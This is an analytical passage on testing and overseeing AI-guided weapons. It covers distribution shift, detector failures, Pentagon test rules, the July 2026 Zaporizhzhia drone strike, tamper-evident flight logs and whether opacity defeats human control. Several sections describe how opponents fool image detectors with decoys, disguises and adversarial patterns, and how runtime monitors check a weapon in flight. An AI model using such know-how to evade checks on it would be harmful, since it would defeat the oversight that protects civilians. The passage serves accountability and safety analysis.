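The 3/*n* limit holds only if the trials resemble use. Engineers call a difference between the two *distribution shift*. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles on dry ground and 5 per cent in snow. If one test picture in 50 shows snow, the overall error rate in testing is about 0.2 per cent. In January, when snow covers everything, the rate is 5 per cent, 25 times higher than in testing.

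The US military met this problem with Project Maven, a program that finds objects in drone and satellite images. An April 2026 paper by ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, says Maven was trained on images from the Middle East and the American war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, analysts tried to use Maven to track refugees there, but it was of little use until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI takes this account from a podcast interview and gives no error rates, so the case doesn't show how large the effect was. Analysts could see that Maven's output was poor, whereas a drone without a link would have gone on attacking whatever it flagged.

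In civilian research, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The programs they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original. If accuracy can fall that much on a close copy of a test, results from a test range in Sweden are a weak guide to how a weapon will perform in a market town in Ukraine.

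Broad training doesn't remove the problem. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust it to do better in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, where they don't test it. The example is hypothetical, but the risk follows from how developers tune such programs.

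### Opponents who look for the failure

Enemies also deliberately try to fool detectors. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Human analysts presumably chose those targets, so decoys can fool people as well as software. But a person who learns about the wooden launchers can start looking for them the same day, whereas developers have to update a drone's software before it can do the same.

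In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how DARPA engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people, using marines who walked around it. Eight marines then tried to reach the robot undetected. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, because the program had learned what walking people look like.

Researchers have also made patterns that exploit weaknesses in a particular program. ARI cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape caused image-recognition software to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

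Deception by an opponent undermines failure rates measured in trials without it, because those rates treat failures as random. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 random encounters can occur in every attack once an opponent knows how to cause it. Deception may also harm civilians who take no part in it. A decoy parked in a village attracts drones to the village. If soldiers disguise army trucks as delivery vans, the other side's developers may lower the score needed to classify a vehicle as a target, and the weapon will then flag more real vans.

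### What an update does to earlier results

Developers can retrain the detector to handle a new decoy, but the result is a different program, and three thousand clean trials of the old version are strictly evidence about the old version. Retraining changes the numbers throughout a network, so a version retrained to ignore wooden launchers may have become worse at recognising ambulances. According to the Pentagon's test rules, training twice on the same images can produce different models, and compressing a model to fit another computer may change its performance.

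Testers can quickly check whether the new version still handles old cases by rerunning it on stored images. But if developers see the results and keep adjusting the program until it passes, the images in effect become training material, and a good score no longer shows how the program will do on new ones. A unit that updates its drones every week has no time for 30,000 fresh trials per version, so it must either rely on older results that may no longer apply or accept knowing less about how the new version performs.

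Assaad and Dorsey note that commercial developers often correct errors with updates after release, and that this may be difficult in military use. Even if an update stops later drones from repeating an error, it cannot undo the harm to people already hit.

### What the main methods can establish for a detector

A simulator can test a detector on millions of scenes, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a child running towards a tank. But 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the simulator's images, which may lack the dust, glare and motion blur of a real camera. Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out, because testers can recreate a suspicious scene outdoors and see whether the real drone fails too. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, accepts in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live tests of every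 combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and wants testers to keep comparing simulations with physical results.

Live trials give the best evidence about the whole weapon because they include the real camera, motor vibration and navigation errors. But they are slow, and test ranges rarely have ordinary traffic. Testers could partly make up for the lack of traffic by flying a drone without a warhead over busy roads and recording what it would have attacked. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that assessed the Pentagon's testing of AI, recommends that test safety rules reflect the different risk uncrewed systems pose to human life. This might allow more such flights. CNAS also warns that technical scores may not match performance in operations.

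In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and searches for disguises, decoys and patterns that fool the program. One success proves that a weakness exists, but finding none does not prove that the program is sound, because the result depends on who is on the team, how much time they have and how much access they have to the software. An enemy who recovers a drone may have months to study it and may find weaknesses that the team missed.

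Formal proof is the only one of these methods that covers every case, but it requires a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small experimental networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each had 300 artificial neurons and took a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. An object detector takes in hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and nobody can write a formula for all the pictures that show an ambulance. A proof might establish that slightly brightening one particular picture will not change its label, or that the control software never arms the warhead when the calculated position is outside a set zone. The second result is valuable, but it does not show whether the calculated position is right.

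#### Runtime monitors

A *runtime monitor* is a separate, usually simpler program that checks the main program during flight and overrides it when it breaks a rule. American F-16s have carried something similar since 2014. If the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, it takes over and pulls up. It works well because it can calculate the danger from the aircraft's position, its speed and a terrain map.

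A drone's monitor could enforce limits of the same kind, such as a boundary, a time after which no attack may begin, or a minimum number of separate looks at the target. It needs no link to an operator, so it is one of the few safeguards that still work after launch. But if the drone misidentifies an ambulance as a truck, the monitor can't catch the error unless it has its own detector that can recognise ambulances.

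A second detector adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two detectors trained on the same pictures may both misidentify the same tractor. Pairing a camera with a heat sensor gives more protection, though both might still misidentify a tractor with a warm engine.

### The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

The most detailed American instructions are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests, meaning tests under realistic conditions. It requires testers to withhold from developers one set of test data, which must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a weapon enters service. Testers must support automatic systems that can disengage a malfunctioning weapon or switch it to a safer mode.

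These rules address most of the problems described above, but much of the monitoring depends on data that a one-way drone without a link cannot send. Under the manual, each programme sets its own required level of performance. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not yet cover a weapon that relies on a large language model to plan its mission, as in the Scout AI test.

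In 2025 the Pentagon added guidebooks for developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) dates from February, and the *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on autonomous systems, dates from September. The Pentagon says on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

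### The office that checks the tests

The armed services run their own operational tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, oversees these tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In January 2025, before that year's cuts, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's testers already lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to test AI.

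On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and end its contractor support. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

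The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the Pentagon's testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Other counts of the earlier staff differ. A defence official gave a figure of 82 civilians in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), while members of Congress gave a figure of 126 posts in a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). On any of these counts, the office lost more than half its civilians within weeks and has since regained some posts.

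The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons besides staffing. The remaining officers still told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO's auditors also concluded that the office's capacity had shrunk. Their conclusion matters because the officers, whose colleagues had lost their jobs, may have judged the cuts too harshly.

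The oversight office may also miss cheap drones because the Pentagon can buy weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. Only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to Senator Warren's office. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the oversight office had received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to monitor more of them.

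The office has had a Senate-confirmed director, Amy Henninger, since 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. In June it was still analysing how many staff it needs. Members of Congress wrote in their August letter that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, and that the Pentagon had not acted on any of 13 testing recommendations that GAO made in December 2025. In its latest annual report, the office promises to overhaul the test manuals and to combine developers' tests with operational ones. Combining them could suit software that changes every month, but independent testers would still need enough people to keep their own data and check the developers' claims.

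### Testing in combat

Ukraine and Russia do much of their testing at the front. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, was inviting foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian troops to test in battle and report back on. Ukraine has also gathered footage that can be used to train AI. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that the system held two million hours of footage.

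There is a serious military case for working this way. Jammers, decoys and camouflage change within weeks, so a drone that spends a year in trials may be outdated when it arrives, and troops who wait for it may die in the meantime. The Pentagon's test office made part of this argument in slides from November 2024, where it predicted that the advantage in future wars would go to the side that improves its software "most rapidly & reliably" (DOT&E, 2024). Testing in real combat also removes much of the difference between test and use that weakens other trials.

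Drones from American start-ups proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam in Ukraine, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal report cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. Use at the front exposed faults that development at home had not removed, which suggests that testing before use can miss some problems. The Brennan Center concludes that the military should test more before it relies on such systems. Both conclusions are reasonable, since experience at the front showed what the earlier tests should have included.

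Militaries learn much less from using a weapon in combat if it has no communications link. At the reported rate of 30 to 50 V2Us a day, Russia would complete 300 flights in six to ten days. But those flights support a claim about the failure rate only if somebody knows how each one ended. A reconnaissance drone may later find a burnt-out vehicle, but it can't show what the detector picked up or who was in the vehicle. Units also have more reason to count destroyed tanks than to look for mistakes. Testing in combat also puts civilians near the target at risk without their consent.

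Armies could get much of the benefit with less of that danger by running the target-selection program on piloted drones. The pilot would make every decision, and the program would only record what it would have attacked. Developers could then compare its choices with the pilot's in current weather and against current decoys, and test each update on fresh video. At the rate Ukraine uses drones, such a trial could quickly collect tens of thousands of encounters. Most would come from the front line, where few civilians remain, so even if the program made no mistakes there, that would be little evidence of how it would perform in a town behind the front.

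## What can investigators learn after a strike?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded that nobody was flying the drone and that its software had picked the final target, the New York Times reported seven weeks later. Few cases offer as much physical evidence that a weapon's software selected the target.

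### The attack

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia builds in large numbers. Its operators had sent it to that petrol station, according to The Insider, and its software is thought to have searched there for propane tanks. It did not reach them because it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Bubynets tried to run as the drone flew towards her and died after reaching hospital.

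If this account is right, the three people died because the drone could not get past a building. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly, and it need not have mistaken the people for anything. People had made the most important choice, to attack a petrol station in a city. A pilot might have aimed at the same tanks, but would have had some chance of seeing the wall and the people beneath it.

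Early reports were different. According to RegioNews's *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), the regional administration announced that evening that a drone had hit the station's grounds, damaged cars, killed two people and wounded nine. The higher toll would make sense if one of the wounded died later. The difference in the place of impact is harder to explain. Officials may have described it loosely in the first hours, but the exact location matters because a hit on a wall short of the tanks is the main sign that the approach went wrong.

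Russia had been attacking several petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since the morning, and Ukrainian forces reportedly brought down 58 drones of various types over the city that day, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). Investigators therefore had to establish which drone had caused this explosion before they could say anything about its software. Ukrainian authorities have opened a war crimes case, which may bring more of the evidence into court.

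### Reading the wreckage

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the Ukrainian reasoning. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones and could read the terrain images and code because neither was encrypted.

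The missing antennas and the radio silence both suggest that nobody was steering the drones, but neither is quite enough evidence alone. An explosion can destroy a small antenna or throw it into the next street. Radio detectors monitor only certain frequencies, and a drone connected through the mobile phone network, as early V2Us were, would be hard to pick out among the phones of a large city. Both armies also steer some drones through a glass fibre that unwinds behind them, which needs no antenna and emits no radio signal. Intact drones are better evidence on all these points because an investigator can check them for a modem or a spool of fibre. Ukraine had several because some failed to explode.

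Even with nobody steering, Rzeczpospolita notes, the drone might have been following a preset route.

The Nvidia computer is powerful enough to run an object detector in flight, and Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst, called it the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. But a drone can use the same computer just to navigate, as the V2U does according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, so finding one shows less than the headlines suggest. The terrain images found in Zaporizhzhia were also for navigation. They are good evidence of the area that planners expected the drone to cross, but no evidence of what it would do on arrival.

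Recovered hardware can help investigators trace how a weapon's parts were supplied. The Insider reports that Ukraine's military intelligence found another Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Russian S-71M cruise missile. Its markings showed that it was made in March 2025, after Western countries had restricted such exports. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot trace them once resellers have them. The manufacturing date shows the earliest that the weapon could have been assembled, which helps sanctions investigators much more than it helps anyone asking why a drone dived.

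The code is the most important find. Rzeczpospolita reported that it showed which kinds of object the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Other accounts mention the tanks only as an example or as the most likely target, so the code may not contain the words "propane tank". If it does, somebody would have had to collect or generate pictures of such tanks and label them, because COCO, the public image collection commonly used to train detectors, has 80 categories, including people, cars and trucks, but no propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the newspaper that the system had learned to follow particular objects in virtual reality, which would be consistent with the use of generated pictures.

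A list of categories shows what a detector can recognise, but not what it detected on 6 July. The program may have marked a tank and started the dive. The aircraft may also have reached stored coordinates and dived without recognising anything, misjudged its height, or lost control after damage from air defences. From the ground, all of these would look like a small aircraft coming down towards a petrol station. As at Velykyi Burluk, investigators could tell them apart only with the stored mission and a record of the last few seconds.

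A record of the drone's flight may exist. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian wire report, describes images and mapping that the drone made along the way, while Meduza and Tom's Hardware describe images loaded beforehand. The difference could be an error in retelling, but pictures taken in flight would be close to a flight record and would include the camera's view shortly before the dive.

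The accounts also differ on which drone's computer the experts read. Meduza reports that it was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware reports that modules came from both this attack and intact drones, while Tu.no reports that the chips came from drones that had not exploded. If Tu.no is right, conclusions about the fatal drone depend on whether it carried the same program as the others. That's likely if the drones came from one production run, but developers who are still experimenting may well load different versions to compare them. The published photographs don't settle this because they show two other drones, which Rzeczpospolita says came from earlier attacks.

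Investigators could also compare many strikes. If drones sent to different fuel stations keep diving at the propane tanks, rather than at the pumps or the shop, a person or software is selecting the tanks. Planners could do this with satellite photographs and coordinates, so the pattern alone would not prove that software recognised the tanks. Rzeczpospolita reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have begun to put plastic sheets at odd angles around the tanks to confuse image recognition. A drone flying to coordinates would still hit a covered tank, while one that searches for the shape of a tank might not. A log of which tanks people had covered and where each drone came down would therefore help to separate the two explanations, if there were enough strikes to rule out luck.

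### The Molniya found a few days earlier

Before the attack, Ukraine had recovered a Molniya without a control antenna. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone specialist who advises the defence ministry, wrote that it had struck a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board. He had previously seen this arrangement only in the V2U. His post, as quoted by UNIAN, was mostly about the future, when navigation, target search and attack "will be fully autonomous".

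The claim became firmer as news outlets repeated it. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reported that the find could indicate autonomous capabilities. Mediafax, another Romanian outlet relying on the same Ukrainian newspaper, stated as fact that the drone follows preset waypoints and then searches for, identifies and attacks a target by itself. The hardware alone can't show that the drone does this, and the reports don't mention any code from this drone.

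Mediafax also identifies the computer in the earlier find as a FlyCore FC-202 board, not a Jetson Orin. Either Russia was trying more than one design or somebody misidentified a part. Either way, the find is weak evidence about the software used on 6 July, but better evidence that the drones used that day were not one-off experiments. By 3 July Beskrestnov was describing mass use of autonomous Molniyas around Zaporizhzhia, according to 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026). He had also told reporters that both armies were in the early stages of testing weapons that select targets. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Russia was testing with very large numbers of drones.

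### Who has checked the findings

Nearly everyone who has examined this wreckage works for Ukraine or relies on access that Ukraine granted. New York Times reporters saw two drones and photographed the module inside each. Nvidia, which has no reason to help either army, confirmed from the photographs that the module was a Jetson Orin. Ukrainian officials are still the source for the analysis of the code, the reported absence of radio signals and the link between the module and the deaths.

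Later reports state the conclusion more confidently but add no new evidence. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider and Tom's Hardware leave out the condition. Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, states the conclusion as fact in its headline. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an automated entry in an incident database, calls the strike one of the first "confirmed" cases and says the drone hit the petrol station, which the investigators' own account contradicts. According to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, Bondar herself does not regard the technology as full autonomy at every stage of an operation.

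Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared in August. When journalists asked about earlier strikes on Kyiv, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov gave the general position that Russia attacks only military or "near-military" sites, Rambler reported. That description is vague enough to include a petrol station. The nearest thing to a Russian comment on the technology is Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), published on 1 July, which presents the Molniya without an antenna as a success of Russian industry. The article takes its facts from Beskrestnov's post, so it doesn't independently confirm the Ukrainian claim, even though Life.ru receives money from a Russian ministry.

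Ukraine could make its case much stronger without revealing anything about its own weapons. It could give an outside laboratory an exact copy of the module's memory, with a record of who had handled the module since its recovery. The laboratory could run the detector on pictures of the petrol station, taken from the direction of the drone's approach, and check whether it marks the tanks. It could repeat the test with the tanks edited out, and compare the programs from several drones to see whether they match. These tests would replace an official's description of the code with results that others could repeat, though they would not recreate the flight of 6 July. Ukraine might hesitate because Russia would learn which weaknesses the Ukrainians had found.

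### With a link and without one

A piloted drone leaves evidence away from the site of its explosion. The crew's ground station may store the video and steering commands, and soldiers often publish the footage. The United Nations commission of inquiry on Ukraine used such videos and interviews with residents when it concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province were crimes against humanity. The videos were valuable because they showed what the pilot could see before attacking.

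The opposing side can sometimes watch a drone's video too. УНІАН describes a new Russian drone that sends analogue video at 3.3 gigahertz, and anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up an unencrypted analogue signal. Intercepted video gives investigators a copy that the launching army cannot delete, but a drone that transmits nothing leaves no video to intercept.

Gerald Mako warns in Small Wars Journal that weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Investigators may have only the wreckage, witnesses and whatever the launching side recorded before the explosion. In a city, security cameras might also show whether the drone changed course as it approached.

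The Zaporizhzhia case partly contradicts Mako's warning. Software that chooses targets has to be on board, so people who recover it can examine it, whereas a pilot's reasons for choosing a target leave no trace in the wreck. Ukrainian investigators seem to have learned more about the intended targets of these drones than they could have from the wreck of a piloted one. They were lucky that the module was unencrypted, and now that the press has reported this, Russia has an obvious reason to encrypt the next batch.

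### What a recorder would have to store

Airliners have carried crash-protected recorders for decades so that investigators don't have to rely on wreckage and witnesses alone. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which would continuously record what the robot's sensors detect and the relevant parts of its internal state. They had in mind mainly civilian machines that work among people. An armed drone would need a record that investigators could use to answer questions like those left open in Zaporizhzhia.

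| Question after the strike | Record needed | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Which program was flying? | Version and digital fingerprint of the software | With the launching unit |
| What could it attack, and where? | Search area, stored coordinates, target list, cut-off scores, time limit, name of the person who approved them | With the launching unit |
| Where did the program calculate that it was? | Estimated position, height and speed, with any sensor faults | On board |
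| What did it detect? | Timed video frames, with the category and score of each marked object, including those it rejected | On board |
| Why did it dive at that moment? | The rule that triggered the attack, arming of the warhead, steering commands | On board |
| Could anybody have stopped it? | Messages received, and the state of any receiver | On board |

The record should include the objects that the program rejected, because they show what else it could have selected. If it selected a propane tank scored at 0.91 over a parked army truck scored at 0.90, an investigator will want to know about the truck.

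To find out why a neural network gave a tank a particular score, which no log would record in words, an engineer could run the same version of the program on the stored frame and reproduce the score. The engineer could then cover parts of the picture and see when the score falls. If it drops sharply when a shadow is removed, the program was relying on the shadow.

A drone can carry enough storage to record its whole flight on video. Video of moderate quality takes about 5 megabits per second, so a 20-minute flight produces about 750 megabytes. The 128-gigabyte drive that Ukraine found in a V2U could hold about 170 such flights. Protecting the recording is harder, because the drive sits beside a warhead. An airliner's armoured recorder typically weighs several kilograms, about as much as a small drone's entire explosive charge. Even heavy recorders can fail. After Turkey shot down a Russian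 Su-24 bomber in 2015, Russia opened the aircraft's recorder in front of foreign specialists and journalists, then announced that damage to the memory chips had made the data unreadable.

A designer could have the drone throw a small memory capsule clear before impact, or transmit its log in a short burst once the dive has begun. A radio signal reveals little at that point because the drone has only a second or two left, and jamming can no longer turn it back. A log without video might take up a few megabytes, probably too much for a cheap transmitter to send in that time, but a summary with one still picture would be far smaller. The drone would need an antenna again, and a receiver within range, perhaps on another drone.

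### Logs that nobody can quietly alter

Investigators also need to know that nobody has rewritten the log. The usual method relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the data changes the fingerprint completely. In a hash chain, each new fingerprint covers the latest entry and the previous fingerprint:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*)

Here *eₙ* is entry number *n* and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40, fingerprint 40 changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. That exposes the change only if an unaltered copy of the last fingerprint exists elsewhere, because a forger with the whole log could recalculate the chain. A drone with a communications link could keep sending its latest fingerprint, which takes only 32 bytes. A drone without a link can't, so its log needs another kind of protection.

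*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, describes a log for machines that an opponent may capture. Before launch, the owner loads a secret key, *A₁*, into the drone's recorder and keeps a copy. The recorder encrypts and seals the first entry with keys derived from *A₁*. It then calculates *A₂* = H(*A₁*), erases *A₁* and uses *A₂* for the next entry, and so on. The function H is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Someone who captures the drone after 500 entries finds only *A₅₀₁*, which doesn't let them read the first 500 entries or change them without the owner noticing. The owner can calculate every key from *A₁* and read the whole log.

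A perfectly preserved log can still be wrong. If the drone's navigation was off by 200 metres, the log will contain the wrong position. An owner who builds the recorder can also design it to leave things out.

### If the enemy finds the recorder

Armies have a serious objection to recorders, because a weapon sent into enemy territory will deliver its recorder to the enemy. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011 and later broadcast footage that it said came from the drone's memory. A log of scores and rejected objects would be more useful to an opponent than footage, since it could reveal which disguises work. The Zaporizhzhia case shows how directly such information can help defenders, who can cover propane tanks once they know that a drone looks for them.

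Storing less on board would partly address the objection that an opponent could learn from a recovered log. The launching unit can keep the search area, target list and cut-off scores, and the drone could erase the working copy it needs in flight before impact. Encryption such as Schneier and Kelsey's protects the rest, except for the detector, which the drone's own computer must be able to read while it runs. An opponent who recovers an intact drone may therefore learn a good deal even if it has no recorder, so an encrypted log adds less to the danger than the objection implies.

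Encrypting the logs creates a problem for outside investigators. If Russia alone could read the log of a Russian drone, a court would have to ask Russia for the key, and Russia could refuse or claim to have lost it. It could also release the logs that clear its troops and withhold the others.

Even an unreadable log would limit how far each side could misrepresent it. Suppose Ukraine recovers one and publishes its fingerprint the same day. Russia could not later present a different log as the original, because the fingerprints would not match. If Ukraine invented a translation of the contents, Russia could disprove it, provided it was willing to release the key. A third party could also hold part of the key. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes how to divide a key among several holders so that, for example, any two of three can reconstruct it. If the defence ministry, a court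 and a neutral body each held a share, the court and the neutral body could open a log without the ministry's consent.

A government at war has little reason to agree to such an arrangement, and nobody can add it after a strike. Delaying disclosure of the logs might make it more acceptable. Developers at the front replace their detectors within weeks or months, while war crimes cases take years, so most of what a log reveals about a weapon's weaknesses would be out of date before a judge read it. The owner would still have to preserve the keys until then, including those to logs that might convict its own officers.

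## Why does opacity weaken human control, and what can be done about it?

A log can help investigators after a strike, but it gives nobody control over the weapon. People control a weapon if they can shape what it does, either by deciding whether, where and how to use it or by correcting it in flight. The argument that opacity takes this control away has four steps:

1. To control a weapon, people must be able to predict what it will do.
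2. To predict what it will do, they must understand how it works or have long experience of how it behaves.
3. People cannot understand an opaque weapon, and nobody has long experience of a new one.
4. If the weapon has no operator link, nobody can correct a wrong prediction after launch.

If each step of this argument were entirely true, people who launch a new, opaque weapon that has no communications link would not control what it attacks. But each step is only partly true, and the exceptions suggest ways to strengthen human control.

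### How much do people need to predict?

People can control some things they can't predict well. A driver on an icy road can't predict how far her car will slide, but she feels it slide and steers against it. Engineers call this feedback control, and the pilot of a remotely operated drone relies on it too. The crew of a drone without a link gets no feedback, so the crew's predictions before launch have to be much better than a remote pilot's.

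Those predictions needn't cover every attack. A gunner can't say where a particular shell will land, but he has tables that show how widely shells scatter, and he can use them to stay clear of houses. Similarly, a commander who knows that two flags in three will be wrong in a valley full of civilian traffic can predict enough to keep the drones away. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* therefore goes too far in arguing that commanders cannot exercise reasonable judgement unless they can reconstruct why a system selected a target. A reliable error rate for the place of use would often be enough, but commanders rarely have one.

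*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes two demands on military AI: it should do what people expect, and it should do so for reasons they can understand. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), the retired British air commodore William Boothby explains why the second demand matters even when a weapon meets the first. A system may pass its tests by reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same faulty logic may later lead to disaster.

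Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Anyone who knows this can predict that the program will fail on a husky in snow, even if nobody has tried it. Understanding how a system works can therefore help people predict what it will do in new conditions, while good test results are a guide only to conditions like those tested.

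Even when a weapon's detector is opaque, a crew can predict some of what the weapon will do from its other features. A drone with 20 minutes of battery can't attack a town an hour's flight away, whatever its detector identifies as a target.

Once the drone is in the air, nobody can correct it, but the crew can correct the next launch if they find out what happened to the last one. If a unit launches 40 drones a day and takes three days to discover a fault, 120 drones will have flown with that fault.

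### A person who checks and a person who only approves

The same opaque program can be fairly safe as an adviser and dangerous as part of a weapon, as Wood and Rebera showed with the recognition program that flags an unarmed person. The guard who reviews the footage doesn't understand the program any better than a weapon's crew would. He prevents the mistake because he has his own view of the scene and nothing happens until he acts. In the valley described earlier, the detector wrongly flags about 20 civilian vehicles. A reviewer who looks at each picture and catches nine in ten of the mistakes leaves two, but one who approves whatever the program flags leaves all 20, the same number as a weapon with no reviewer.

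The neuroscientist Uri Maoz argued in MIT Technology Review in April 2026 that human involvement often provides little protection because people do not fully understand how AI systems work inside. His essay appears in the Italian edition as *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata sull'IA è un'illusione* ("Why thinking that humans can intervene in an AI-based war is an illusion"). A person who can't tell what the system is doing may approve an attack without knowing what it involves.

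This argument is most convincing when the person has no independent evidence to check. An operator with a clear picture can see that a program has mistaken a truck for a rocket launcher, but may have no way to check a recommendation to bomb a house based on patterns in thousands of phone records. Wood and Rebera add that supervisors may be too slow to intervene or may trust the machine too readily. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise says that the value of a human in the loop depends on whether that person can exercise appropriate judgement.

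Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* defends current practice by pointing out that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review targets and commanders make the final decision. Those are real safeguards if each person has the time and information to disagree. But their involvement alone doesn't answer Maoz's objection, which is about how much they can contribute.

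An attack on a school shows how hard it can be to attribute a particular mistake to opacity. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, calls the attack close to the scenario Maoz warned about, since US forces had used AI tools to process intelligence during the campaign. But the reply adds that a preliminary US military investigation attributed the mistake to outdated intelligence, and that public satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. A perfectly transparent program using the same outdated intelligence could have made the same mistake. UNIDIR (2025) lists both poor, missing or biased data and the "black box" nature of military AI as causes of its unpredictable results.

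For drones without a communication link, Maoz's argument is mainly a warning that restoring the link helps only if the person at the other end can see something worth checking and has time to act on it.

### Soldiers and dogs are opaque too

Commanders have always relied on soldiers whose brains they can't inspect, and armies have used animals for thousands of years, so opacity alone doesn't rule out control. *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, by the philosopher Nathan Wood, uses these examples to show that trust doesn't require transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

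The comparison with soldiers works as an argument against demanding a full explanation of every machine decision, but it is a weaker defence of present weapons. An officer has lived among people all his life, so he can predict a great deal about a soldier he met yesterday, such as that the soldier will recognise a child in a winter coat. He has no such experience of neural networks, which may fail in ways that no person would. The officer can also question the soldier, who can object to an order before an attack and explain a mistake afterwards. Boothby thinks this is the main difference between human and machine error, because people can learn promptly from a mistake they understand.

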